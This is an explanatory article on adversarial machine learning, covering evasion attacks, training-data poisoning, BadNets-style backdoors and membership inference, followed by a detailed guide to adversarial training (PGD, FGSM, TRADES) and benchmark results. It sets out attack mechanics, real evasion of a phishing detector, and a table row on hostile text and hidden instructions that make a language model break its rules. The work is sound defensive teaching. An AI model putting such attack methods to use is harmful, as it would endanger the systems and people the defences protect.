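# Remedies for machine learning models that fail robustness checks: adversarial training, differential privacy and others

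## What a failed robustness check shows and how to pick a remedy

A machine learning model learns its behaviour from examples, and a model that answers well on ordinary data can still fail when somebody deliberately tries to make it fail. A robustness check tests for that kind of failure. The tester may make small changes to the inputs and count the new errors, plant bad examples in the training data, or try to work out from the model's answers whose records were used to train it. A remedy, which researchers more often call a defence, is a change to the data, the training, the model or the surrounding system that is meant to correct the failure. The field is called adversarial machine learning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks and remedies from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,000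 papers on the subject from 2021 to July 2024.

Most of these remedies work against the attack they were designed for but do much less against others. This is partly because of how the attacks work, and partly because researchers have to describe an attacker narrowly before they can defend against one.

### Losses, gradients and small changes

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, for example by labelling a photograph as a frog or an email as spam. It receives an image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark for image classifiers, holds 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers, and researchers usually scale them to run from 0 to 1.

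The classifier outputs a probability for each class. Its loss is a single number for how wrong that output is, most often minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the right class. The loss is 0.11 if that probability is 90% and 2.30 if it is 10%. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable number, that give the rate at which the loss rises when that number increases slightly. Training computes the slopes for the model's internal numbers, called weights, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

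An attacker can use the same arithmetic to change the image while keeping the weights fixed. The attacker computes the slope of the loss for each pixel value and moves that value in the direction that raises the loss. Each change has little effect alone, but the effects add up across 3,072 values. Suppose the slopes average 0.01 in size (an invented figure) and the attacker may change each value by 8/255, about 3% of its range. The loss then rises by roughly 0.031 × 3,072 × 0.01, or 0.96, which lowers the probability of the right class from 90% to about 34%. This estimate assumes that the slopes stay constant, but in real models they change as the image changes, so stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. The best known is projected gradient descent (PGD), which also brings the image back within the allowed change whenever a step takes it outside.

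Researchers call the size of the allowed change to an input the perturbation size, r, and measure it with a norm, a rule that reduces a set of changes to one number. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Usual limits on CIFAR-10 are r = 8/255 in L∞ and r = 0.5 in L2. Each limit allows some changes that the other forbids. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 stays within the L∞ limit but gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit. Changing a single value by half its range stays within the L2 limit but is about sixteen times the L∞ limit. A model can therefore pass a test in one norm and fail in the other. A crop or a blur can exceed both limits and still leave the picture readable.

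Such a test measures clean accuracy, the share of test inputs the model classifies correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy, the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack the tester tried within size r.

### Four attacks

An evasion attack alters an input at the time of use so that a trained model gets it wrong. The altered input is called an adversarial example. The pixel attacks above are evasion attacks, but the change can also be physical. Vassilev and colleagues describe black and white stickers on road signs that made a sign classifier fail.

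Poisoning corrupts a model through its training data. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to retrain its spam filter so that it would let their later malicious mail through. The filter was vulnerable because it kept learning from the mail it received.

A backdoor is a poisoning attack that uses a trigger. In BadNets (2017), the first published example, Gu and co-workers added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels on those images to a class they had chosen. The model learned to assign any image with the patch to that class, and a tester who used only ordinary images had little chance of noticing.

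In membership inference, an attacker tries to determine whether a record, such as a patient's file, was in the training data, without altering the model or any data. Models tend to have a lower loss on the records they trained on, so a simple and widely used attack computes the loss on the record and guesses "member" if it is below the average loss on training records. If the training data came from a study of people with a rare disease, learning that a patient's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

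### The threat model

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, what they know, what they can access and how much they can change. Vassilev and colleagues list three goals: making the system useless to others, making it give wrong answers, and getting private information out of it. The attacker may have access to the training data, the labels, the model's weights, the source code or the inputs at the time of use. Some attackers can only send queries and read the answers. How much the attacker can change is measured by r for an evasion attack and by the number of training records they control for poisoning.

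The usual terms for an attacker's knowledge are white-box (the attacker knows everything, including the weights), black-box (next to nothing) and gray-box (anything in between). *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) collects examples of researchers using these terms inconsistently. An attacker who knows the model but has not seen the training data is "white-box" in one paper and "gray-box" in another. A reader judging a test report does better to ignore the label and look for a list of the information the attacker had.

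### A threat model the laboratory left out

In practice, attackers have mostly used cruder methods than the tests do. The clearest case concerns a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake login pages that imitate a bank or a shop to collect passwords. The detector combined several models that examined an image of the page, and it sent pages on which it was uncertain to human analysts. Among 4,600 of these uncertain samples, Apruzzese and colleagues identified 100 adversarial examples, as Vassilev and colleagues report. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred parts of the image, and none of the examples showed signs of gradient calculations.

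*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar system that makes it easier to see how such tricks can work. The detector compares a page with stored pages of well-known brands. If the page closely resembles a brand's page without being one, the detector blocks it. If the resemblance is low, the detector lets the page through as an unrelated site, and anything in between is queued for a person to inspect. A blurred logo presumably lowers the resemblance score below the range that gets blocked, while a hurried customer still takes the page for the bank's.

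No test at r = 8/255 includes these changes. The most common was a wrongly styled company name, which appeared on 25 of the 100 pages, according to counts reprinted in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024). Blurred logos appeared on 23, cropping on 20 and masking on 3, and some pages used several tricks at once. Laboratory attacks usually make changes too small to see, but these attackers didn't, because they only had to avoid alarming the victim. In the same paper's user study, participants caught more than 80% of phishing pages with typing errors but only 27% of those with an odd image at the bottom, which they had to scroll down to see.

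This case is limited evidence. The counts are based on two researchers' guesses about the attackers' strategies, which they could not check with the attackers. The reported number of uncertain pages also varies. In their conference talk, Apruzzese and colleagues gave it as 9,000 for July 2022 and added that the vast majority were simply unlike anything in the training data. The sample is also biased because it includes only pages that left the detector uncertain. A really good gradient attack would have made the detector confident that the page was harmless, so no analyst would have seen it. The researchers answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

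The identity service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. US prosecutors say that a New Jersey man later got past the checks with wigs as part of a $2.5 million fraud. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) concluded that unsophisticated attacks were more likely than sophisticated ones and just as hard to defend against. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues objected in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that defence papers mostly studied abstract games with no specific security concern behind them. A remedy that succeeds in such a game may be a real advance and still not help a deployed system such as a phishing detector.

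### Surviving attacks and having a proof

Remedies differ in the kind of evidence behind them. Some have only resisted the attacks tried so far. This evidence has often proved unreliable, because researchers tested new defences against weak attacks and stronger ones later broke them. Vassilev and colleagues recount how Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and how Tramèr and co-workers later broke thirteen defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Some broken defences had only hidden the gradient that attacks follow (gradient masking) without removing the weakness.

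Other remedies come with a proof. For evasion, the proof is a certificate that no change within a stated size can alter a particular prediction. For membership inference, it is differential privacy, which guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any output of training by at most a stated amount. A better attack cannot invalidate either guarantee, but each holds only within its threat model too. For example, a certificate for L2 changes up to r = 0.5 does not guarantee that the prediction will stay the same when an image is cropped.

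NIST's 2025 taxonomy names three classes of defence against evasion attacks that had proved resilient. Adversarial training adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data as the model learns. Randomised smoothing runs the model on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and returns the most frequent prediction, which yields a certificate of robustness. Formal verification uses logical and numerical analysis of the network to prove that no small change to the input can alter the prediction.

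All three remedies have drawbacks. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy and takes a lot of computation, because attacks must be generated throughout training. Randomised smoothing also lowers accuracy and typically certifies only some of the test inputs. Formal verification scales badly to large networks and supports only certain arithmetic operations. There are also trade-offs with fairness guarantees. Vassilev and colleagues call it an open problem to design models that resist evasion and stay accurate. They also note that most remedies in the field are empirical, adopted because they appeared to work, and that new attacks may defeat them.

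### Diagnosing a failure

The following example, including its figures, is invented. A clinic has trained a classifier on skin photographs of 50,000 patients. Visitors to its website upload a picture and get back "see a dermatologist" or "no action needed", with a confidence score. The clinic commissions two tests. In the first, a tester with a full copy of the model makes L∞ changes of up to 8/255 to the pictures, and accuracy drops from 92% to 3%. In the second, a tester with access only to the website guesses whether each photograph in a set was in the training data. Half of them were, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time, but the tester is right 68% of the time.

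The diagnosis starts with the stage that the attack went through: the training data, the input or the output. For the clinic, this was clearly the input in the first test and the output in the second. The stage is harder to identify when one small patch fools a model on nearly every image. The likely explanation is a backdoor, which has to be addressed in the training data. But researchers have also found universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool models without backdoors on most images, and these are an evasion problem. Universal perturbations tend to work on other networks too, so a sensible check is to try the patch on a second model with training data from a different source. If the patch doesn't fool the second model, a backdoor from the first model's training data becomes more likely.

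The next thing to consider is how much access the test assumed. The clinic's first tester had the model's weights. Such white-box tests are run mainly because they are the right way to find the worst case, but they don't estimate how often attacks will happen. The second tester used only what an ordinary visitor has, plus the sample of known photographs for scoring the guesses.

A real attacker may not have full access to the model. *Mitigating Adversarial Gray-Box Attacks Against Phishing Detectors* (2022) assumes the attacker has partial knowledge of the detector, which seems a fair default for other applications too. Keeping the weights secret protects a model less than it appears to, because an attacker can train a substitute model, compute gradients on it and try the resulting images on the target, which they often fool. An attacker with no substitute can query the target instead, and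 recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

The number of queries is a poor measure of an attacker's effort, though. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector. The winning team needed only 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing pages. The attacker's potential gain matters more. Someone might want the clinic's classifier to flag a harmless mole so that an insurer pays for treatment, and the obvious tools for that are a felt pen and bad lighting. The membership attacker could be an employer who has a photograph of a job applicant's arm and would learn from a correct guess that the applicant was a patient at a skin clinic. That attacker needs only what the website offers, so the second failure is already a practical risk.

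Before retraining a model, its owner should ask whether a measure outside the model would be enough. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a system of several layers, the first of which are meant to stop attacks at scale, such as those that depend on floods of queries. They add that these first layers can block most attacks and need not use machine learning. The system also delays its answer, so a spammer gets little feedback to learn from. The clinic could require a login, cap the number of uploads per day and stop showing the confidence score.

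Each of these makes attacks harder, but none prevents them entirely. Some evasion and membership attacks need only the final label. Vassilev and colleagues warn, in discussing model theft, that determined attackers can get around query limits. A limit is even weaker against membership inference, since the simple loss attack needs only one query per photograph. Hiding the score helps more there, because the attacker uses it to compute the loss. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge are worth having, because such attackers are the common ones. That is a good argument for requiring a login and hiding the score, but a weaker one for leaving the model unchanged when an attack could reveal somebody's medical history.

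### From failure to remedy

If the outside measures fall short, the type of failure narrows the choice of remedy. The table mostly follows the NIST taxonomy. DP-SGD, in the seventh row, is the standard way to train with differential privacy. It limits each record's influence on every weight update, then adds random noise. Smaller values of the privacy budget (ε, δ) mean a stronger privacy guarantee.

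| What failed | Candidate remedies | What they promise | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes to inputs cause errors | Adversarial training | Higher robust accuracy against changes like those in training | Other norms and larger changes; no proof; lower clean accuracy |
| The same, where the owner needs a guarantee | Randomised smoothing; formal verification | A certificate for a particular prediction, up to a stated r | Inputs without a certificate; changes the norm does not describe; very large networks, for verification |
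| Visible tricks such as crops, blurs and disguises | Training images with the same tricks; human review of uncertain cases; checks outside the model | Fewer successes for cheap attacks | The next trick |
| Poisoning lowers accuracy across the board | Filters on the training data; training methods that limit the pull of outliers | Less damage from records that look unusual | Poisoned records that look normal |
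| Poisoning changes the answer for a few chosen inputs | Access control and records of origin for the data; differential privacy | Fewer chances to insert records; less influence for each one | Attacks with many records; lower accuracy |
| A backdoor responds to a trigger | Reconstruction of the trigger; pruning, fine-tuning or retraining | A model that ignores the trigger | Triggers that vary from input to input or spread over the whole image |
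| Membership inference succeeds | Differential privacy, usually through DP-SGD | An upper limit on any attacker's success, which depends on (ε, δ) | Theft of the model; facts about whole groups; lower accuracy |
| Hostile text makes a language model break its rules | Safety training; limits on what the application lets the model's output do | Fewer successful attacks, and less damage from the rest | New wordings; instructions hidden in documents the model reads |

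Differential privacy appears in two rows because it limits how much a single training record can change the model. Targeted poisoning and membership inference both depend on that change, so the limit hampers both. Evasion does not depend on it, since the attacker does not alter any training records. The clinic's failures fall in the first and seventh rows, and no remedy in the table addresses both.

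## Adversarial training: how to do it

Adversarial training is the usual remedy for a model that fails on slightly altered inputs, as the clinic's classifier did in its first test. It adjusts the weights to give a low loss on the worst version of each training image that an attacker could produce by a change of size at most r, whereas ordinary training uses only the unaltered images.

### The min-max objective

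Researchers write this goal as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le r} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

In the formula, an image x has the correct label y. The attacker adds a change δ, which holds one number for each pixel value, and the condition under "max" keeps each number between −r and r. The model f, with weights θ, produces an output for x + δ, and L is the loss of that output given the label y. The maximisation picks the δ with the highest loss. E is the average over D, the whole population of images and labels that the model has to handle. Nobody has all of D, so in practice the average is taken over the training set. The minimisation looks for the θ with the lowest average worst-case loss. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) use this form with r = 8/255 in *Adversarial Robustness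 Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. For an L2 attacker, only the condition under "max" changes.

The label y stays the same for every δ. The formula therefore assumes that no change within r alters what the picture shows, which is false for some images.

For example, suppose a model with three inputs has weights (2, −1, 0.5) and answers "yes" whenever the weighted sum of its inputs is above zero. For the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.4), the score is 1.0 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.0. An attacker who can change each input by at most r and wants a "no" lowers the first input, raises the second and lowers the third, each by the full r, because smaller changes would lower the score less. The score drops by r × (2 + 1 + 0.5), or 3.5r. With r = 0.1 the score is still 0.65, but with r = 0.3 it is −0.05 and the answer changes to "no".

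A second model, with weights (2, 0, 0), illustrates the minimisation. It gives the same score of 1.0 on this input, so the ordinary training loss here is the same for both models. But the worst change lowers the second model's score by only 2r, which leaves 0.4 at r = 0.3, so adversarial training favours it. The second model does not use two of the input's three values, and if those values carry useful information, it will make more mistakes on ordinary data. This is one way to understand why adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy.

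### One step or many

In the linear model, the signs of the weights tell the attacker everything. A neural network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but for very small changes the gradient of the loss does the same job. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published in 2014, treats the network as if it were linear all the way out to r:

$$\delta = r\cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y)\big)$$

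Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of L with respect to the image, and "sign" replaces each nonzero slope with +1 or −1, so the corresponding pixel value moves by the full r. The attack needs one gradient and one step. It finds the worst L∞ change exactly if the network is linear over that range, but its result can be far from the worst if the slopes change within that range.

In 2017, Madry and co-workers based adversarial training on PGD instead, whose small steps can follow the slopes as they change. The attack starts from a random δ within the allowed range and repeats

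$$\delta^{t} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-r,\,r]}\Big(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t-1}),y)\big)\Big)$$

where α is the step size and "clip" cuts every number back to the range from −r to r. A common choice for r = 8/255 is ten steps of α = 2/255. Take a pixel value whose change starts at +3/255, with a gradient that keeps pointing upwards. The change grows to 5/255, then 7/255, then 9/255, which the clipping brings back to 8/255. If the gradient later reverses, the change can reverse too. Ten steps cover 20/255, and the allowed range is only 16/255 wide, so every value has time to reach either end. For an L2 attacker, the projection shrinks the whole change until its length is at most r. Implementations also keep the pixel values themselves between 0 and 1.

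PGD usually finds a much more damaging change to the input than FGSM does, but it isn't guaranteed to find the worst one, so adversarial training doesn't prove that a model is robust.

### The training loop and its cost

The full procedure puts the attack inside the ordinary training loop:

1. Take a batch of training images, typically 128, with their labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run ten PGD steps on each image from a random start.
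3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the original labels.
4. Move the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss.
5. Discard the altered images and take the next batch.

The fifth step matters because the altered images exploit weaknesses of the current weights, and those weaknesses change when the weights change. Adversarial examples prepared in advance would mostly train the model against weaknesses it no longer has.

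*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses settings typical of current papers. Training runs for 100 epochs (passes through the training data), with a learning rate (which scales each weight update) of 0.1, divided by 10 at epoch 75 and again at epoch 90. With these settings, plain adversarial training of a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, reached 85.04% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 44.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks commonly used as a benchmark.

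Bartoldson and colleagues measured the loop's compute in forward passes, where one forward pass means running the network once. Computing the slopes for all the weights takes as much compute as about two more passes, so an ordinary training step takes three. A PGD step takes about two, because it needs slopes only for the image. Ten PGD steps take 20 and the weight update that follows takes three, which makes 23, or nearly eight times ordinary training. Their version uses a more elaborate loss, TRADES, and takes 27 forward passes per step, nine times ordinary training. A loop with a single FGSM step takes five, or 1.7 times ordinary training.

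### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training can fail completely, though that difference makes it attractive. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with four kinds of one-step attack. A WideResNet is a standard image network, and this one has 28 layers and is ten times the basic width. The table shows each model's clean accuracy, then its accuracy under AutoAttack at the r it was trained for.

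| One-step training attack | r = 4/255 | r = 8/255 | r = 12/255 | r = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 87.86% / 61.58% | 84.89% / 0.00% | 80.23% / 0.00% | 74.61% / 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random start | 86.58% / 54.85% | 80.14% / 35.77% | 61.65% / 0.00% | 69.20% / 0.00% |
| FGSM with stronger noise | 86.34% / 59.81% | 74.73% / 41.65% | 62.56% / 30.17% | 52.89% / 22.50% |
| Step adapted to the gradient | 85.71% / 62.12% | 79.81% / 42.43% | 71.12% / 32.13% | 58.43% / 25.89% |

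At r = 8/255, plain FGSM training produced a model with about 85% clean accuracy that resisted the one-step attack used in training but had no robustness to multi-step attacks. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting.

A model's loss on FGSM images can fall because the model has become robust, or because its gradient at the clean image has changed so that a full-length step produces a harmless image while other changes within r still cause errors. The second case is a form of gradient masking. The training loss doesn't distinguish the two cases because it is computed only on the image produced by that one step.

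Mehouachi and Jabari link the collapse to gradients concentrated in a few pixels. FGSM moves every input value equally, however small its slope, so its direction can differ a lot from the gradient's. The cosine of the angle between the two is the sum of the absolute slopes, divided by the gradient's L2 length times the square root of the number of inputs. In the three-input model, with slopes of size 2, 1 and 0.5, the angle is about 28 degrees. With slopes of 2, 0.01 and 0.01, it would be about 54 degrees. In their experiments, the gradient became concentrated at about the time the model collapsed.

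That timing alone doesn't show that concentration causes the collapse. Better evidence is in the last row of the table, where they made the step follow the gradient more closely whenever the gradient was concentrated. This prevented the collapse in all their CIFAR-10 runs. But the method still collapsed late in training on CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 classes, when it used settings chosen on CIFAR-10.

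Adding noise before the step is simpler. Wong, Rice and Kolter proposed a random start in 2020, and it helps at 8/255 but fails at 12/255. Stronger noise worked at every setting in the table. Mehouachi and Jabari also found that training against L2 changes did not collapse, but their L2 limit was 32/255, a quarter of the usual 0.5.

Running PGD on held-out images throughout training can reveal the collapse as a sudden drop in accuracy. Clean accuracy and one-step tests don't reveal it. At r = 8/255, the model with no robustness has the highest clean accuracy of the four. In one of Mehouachi and Jabari's runs, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 47% to 16% at epoch 37. The best weights saved before the collapse, from epoch 33, reached 39.21% under AutoAttack. Two more runs of the same recipe, which differed only in their random numbers, did not collapse and averaged 49.34%. Every run needs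 this monitoring because a one-step recipe that worked once can fail the next time.

Some refined one-step methods come close to the robustness of PGD training in less than half the training time. Mehouachi and Jabari reprint results from a 2026 benchmark by Pan and Yao, all for a ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, the best one-step method reached 50.10% accuracy under AutoAttack and took 1.47 times as long to train as plain FGSM. PGD training with averaged weights reached 50.49% and took 3.52 times as long as plain FGSM. On CIFAR-100, however, the same one-step method reached only 14.41%, against 26.90% for PGD. Someone with a single model to repair will probably do better with ten-step PGD. One-step training makes more sense for a team that trains many models and can discard a few.

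### Choosing the norm and r

The norm and r should come from the threat model, because training against the wrong kind of change is hard to make up for later.

Increasing r lowers clean accuracy, from 85.71% at r = 4/255 to 58.43% at 16/255 in the last row of the table. The model trained for 16/255 faces a harder attack, but it also misclassifies about two in five unperturbed images, which few owners would accept. Papers usually use 8/255 on CIFAR-10, which makes their results comparable. That comparability is no reason to choose the same value for a deployed system.

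One practical way to set an upper limit on r is to show attacked images to people who know the task. If they start to disagree about the label, r is too large, because training still uses the original label. The clinic could show its dermatologists photographs attacked at several values of r. An r large enough to let an attack blur the edge of a mole would teach the classifier wrong diagnoses.

### The TRADES loss

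Plain adversarial training computes the loss only on altered images. TRADES, which Zhang and co-workers published in 2019, uses the original as well:

$$L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) + \beta\cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. In the second, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are the same. The attack inside the loop looks for the δ that makes this difference largest. The number β sets how much weight training gives to stable answers relative to correct ones.

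Suppose a two-class model gives the right class a probability of 90% on the clean image and 60% on the altered one. The ordinary loss is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23. With the divergence weighted by β = 5, the value Bartoldson and colleagues used, the total loss is 1.24, nearly all of it from the weighted divergence. If the right class still gets 85% on the altered image, the divergence is only 0.01 and the total falls to about 0.16. The model classifies the altered image correctly in both cases, but TRADES penalises the larger drop in confidence much more heavily.

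On RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack, TRADES has higher robust accuracy than the 2017 method of Madry and co-workers on networks of the same design (53.08% against 44.04%), but lower clean accuracy (84.92% against 87.14%). The perturbation radius r for TRADES was slightly smaller, at 7.9/255. It is unclear how much of the gain in robust accuracy comes from the TRADES loss function, because the choice of when to stop training can make a similar difference.

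### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training can also lead to robust overfitting, which Rice, Wong and Kolter described in 2020. After a certain point in training, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on new ones. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, this decline is gradual and also affects PGD training.

The standard remedy is early stopping. The trainer sets aside some training images (Pan and Yao's benchmark holds out 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000), attacks them with PGD after each epoch and keeps the weights from the epoch with the highest robust accuracy. RobustBench lists a robust accuracy of 53.42% for the model of Rice and co-workers, slightly higher than for TRADES, but their network was twice as wide. Comparisons between training methods are therefore hard to trust unless each method was stopped at its best epoch.

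Weight averaging also improves robustness. The trainer keeps a second copy of the weights and moves it a little towards the current ones after every update. Bartoldson and colleagues keep 99.5% of the old average each time. In Pan and Yao's results on CIFAR-10, averaging raised the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD training from 44.33% to 50.49% and increased training time by about 1%, but clean accuracy fell from 85.35% to 82.36%.

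The labels also contribute to the problem. Gonçalves and colleagues cite a finding that "hard" labels, which assign 100% probability to the right class, often lead to robust overfitting. Label smoothing assigns that class slightly less and spreads the rest over the other classes. That seems sensible for an attacked image, which may look a little like another class.

### Larger models and more data

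Robust models need more capacity than ordinary ones. In 2021, Gowal and co-workers trained networks of three sizes with the same 100 million synthetic images. RobustBench lists their robust accuracy as 58.50% for the smallest (a type of ResNet-18), 63.38% for a WideResNet-28-10 and 66.10% for a WideResNet-70-16.

Data make an even larger difference. The same WideResNet-70-16 design appears on the leaderboard with several training sets. In 2020, Gowal and co-workers got 57.14% with CIFAR-10 alone and 65.87% when they added images from elsewhere. In 2023, Wang and co-workers reached 70.69% with 50 million synthetic images. Gowal's team had used twice as many to reach 66.10%. Wang's team attributes the improvement to better diffusion models, the image generators that made the training data.

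Bartoldson and colleagues trained models on synthetic images from seven generator settings, ranging in quality from poor to very good, and confirmed that better images gave lower losses for the same amount of computation. For most of their strongest models, they mixed one real CIFAR-10 image with every seven synthetic ones, though a model trained only on synthetic images still reached 71.7%.

They also found that Wang's team had used too large a network for the compute available. Wang's network had 267 million weights and reached 70.69%, while a network with 79 million weights, trained on more data with the same total compute, reached 71.59%. They advise increasing the number of weights and the number of images at about the same rate. Using a network half the ideal size adds only about 10% to the training compute, and the smaller model takes less compute to run.

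Training on generated images does not suit every task. CIFAR-10 has simple classes, such as frogs, and a generator can produce convincing examples of them. But no biopsy can confirm the label of a synthetic photograph of a suspicious mole, so the label is a guess. For clinical use, it would be safer to start with more real photographs or a network already trained on related images.

### The record so far

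The table shows the CIFAR-10 record over time at L∞ r = 8/255. All figures are from RobustBench. The numbers after each network's name are its depth and width.

| Training method | Year | Network | Data beyond CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | WideResNet-28-10 | None | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Madry and co-workers | 2017 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
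| Zhang and co-workers (TRADES) | 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Rice and co-workers | 2020 | WideResNet-34-20 | None | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| Gowal and co-workers | 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Extra images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Wang and co-workers | 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

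Among the best models, the loss of clean accuracy has fallen from more than seven points in 2017 to about one. But the comparison favours adversarial training, since the ordinary model was much smaller and had no extra data. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that the best models are often very large and come from industrial laboratories with big computing budgets. Setting the 2024 record took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, even though the benchmark contains only thumbnail pictures in ten classes.

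Bartoldson's model was still at the top of RobustBench in April 2026. Progress may have slowed, but the list had no methods from 2025 or later, so it may also be that fewer people submit models. The ranking needs some care because scores depend on the attack used. The runner-up, which added a filtering step to Bartoldson's network, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack. That looked like a new record until a more suitable attack reduced the score to 73.10%.

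Newer work often reports gains on small networks instead. Gonçalves and colleagues add a module that rescales the signals inside the network and use adversarial training. For the ResNet-18 mentioned earlier, the module raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 49.12% to 58.66%. Under AutoAttack, a stronger test, it raised accuracy only about a third as much, from 44.28% to 47.28%.

Accuracy is much lower on harder tasks. The best robust accuracy that RobustBench lists for CIFAR-100 is 42.66%, with 75.22% clean accuracy. ImageNet, the standard large benchmark, has 1,000 classes and about 150,000 values per image, so an attacker can change nearly fifty times as many values as on CIFAR-10. Mehouachi and Jabari started with a ResNet-50 trained normally on ImageNet and trained it for 15 more epochs with their one-step method. Its robust accuracy was 37.94% at r = 2/255, 28.35% at 4/255 and 19.79%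 at 6/255, with clean accuracy around 50%. With plain FGSM training, robust accuracy collapsed to 0.08% at 6/255, slightly below random guessing.

These ImageNet figures are well below the best results because they come from a method that uses little compute, on a medium-sized network. They also come from a 50-step PGD attack, and AutoAttack would probably lower them. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which larger models generally did better on ImageNet under AutoAttack, as they do on CIFAR-10.

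### Why the curve may flatten near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know how far more computation could take the CIFAR-10 record. They ran more than 200 training runs, with networks of 6 to 316 million weights and 5 to 100 million images, and fitted curves to the results. One of the curves has the form

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

where L is now the loss on attacked test images, N the number of weights and D the number of training images. The fit supplies the other five numbers. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. With perfect synthetic images, two versions of the fit put E at 0.48 and 0.52, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Getting there would take around 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time.

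The estimate extrapolates to 10³⁰, about a billion times the compute used for the paper's best model, and assumes today's method and one family of networks. It is good evidence that buying more processors won't solve the problem soon, but much weaker evidence for the ceiling's exact value.

The team then examined the images to check whether a ceiling made sense. Their best model got 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images wrong. Three team members and GPT-4, a language model that can read images, tried to classify those images. People did about 25% worse on the attacked versions than on the originals, so the attack had misled them as well. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the right label or one person did so with high confidence. 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the model, because the attack had made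 the image look like another class. The others no longer showed any clear object.

Such images break the assumption that the label stays correct under every change within r. They are more likely when the target is a robust model, because it resists most of the meaningless patterns that fool an ordinary model, and the attack has to alter features that people also use. A model that classified these images as people do would lose points, because the benchmark uses the original label, which no longer fits.

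Assuming people would classify the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked set would be 90.46%, very close to the ceiling from the curves. The match is suggestive, but three colleagues are a small sample, and nobody checked those 7,371 images. The attack was also aimed at the model, and one aimed at people could well lower their score further.

Invalid images also explain only part of the current gap. Without them, Bartoldson's model scores 79.49%, while the estimate for people rises to 96.46%. Of the 2,629 images the model got wrong, 1,902 still counted as readable under the team's rule.

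## Where adversarial training stops protecting

Adversarial training lowers a model's loss only on the changes that the training attack can produce, which are limited to size r in one norm. Other changes never enter the loss, so any resistance to them is a side effect. This side effect is sometimes large, which makes the method's limits easy to miss.

### What each limit allows

The two usual limits on changes to CIFAR-10 images, r = 8/255 in L∞ and r = 0.5 in L2, each allow changes that the other forbids. The L∞ limit lets an attacker change all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255. The L2 limit allows a change of that size in only 254 values, or about 2.3/255 in all of them, but it also lets the attacker change a single value by 127/255. Adversarial training under one limit therefore doesn't cover every change the other allows.

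The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes. A common limit on CIFAR-10 is 12, which is enough to move 12 of an image's 3,072 values across their whole range. Moving every value by 8/255, as the L∞ limit allows, gives an L1 size of about 96.

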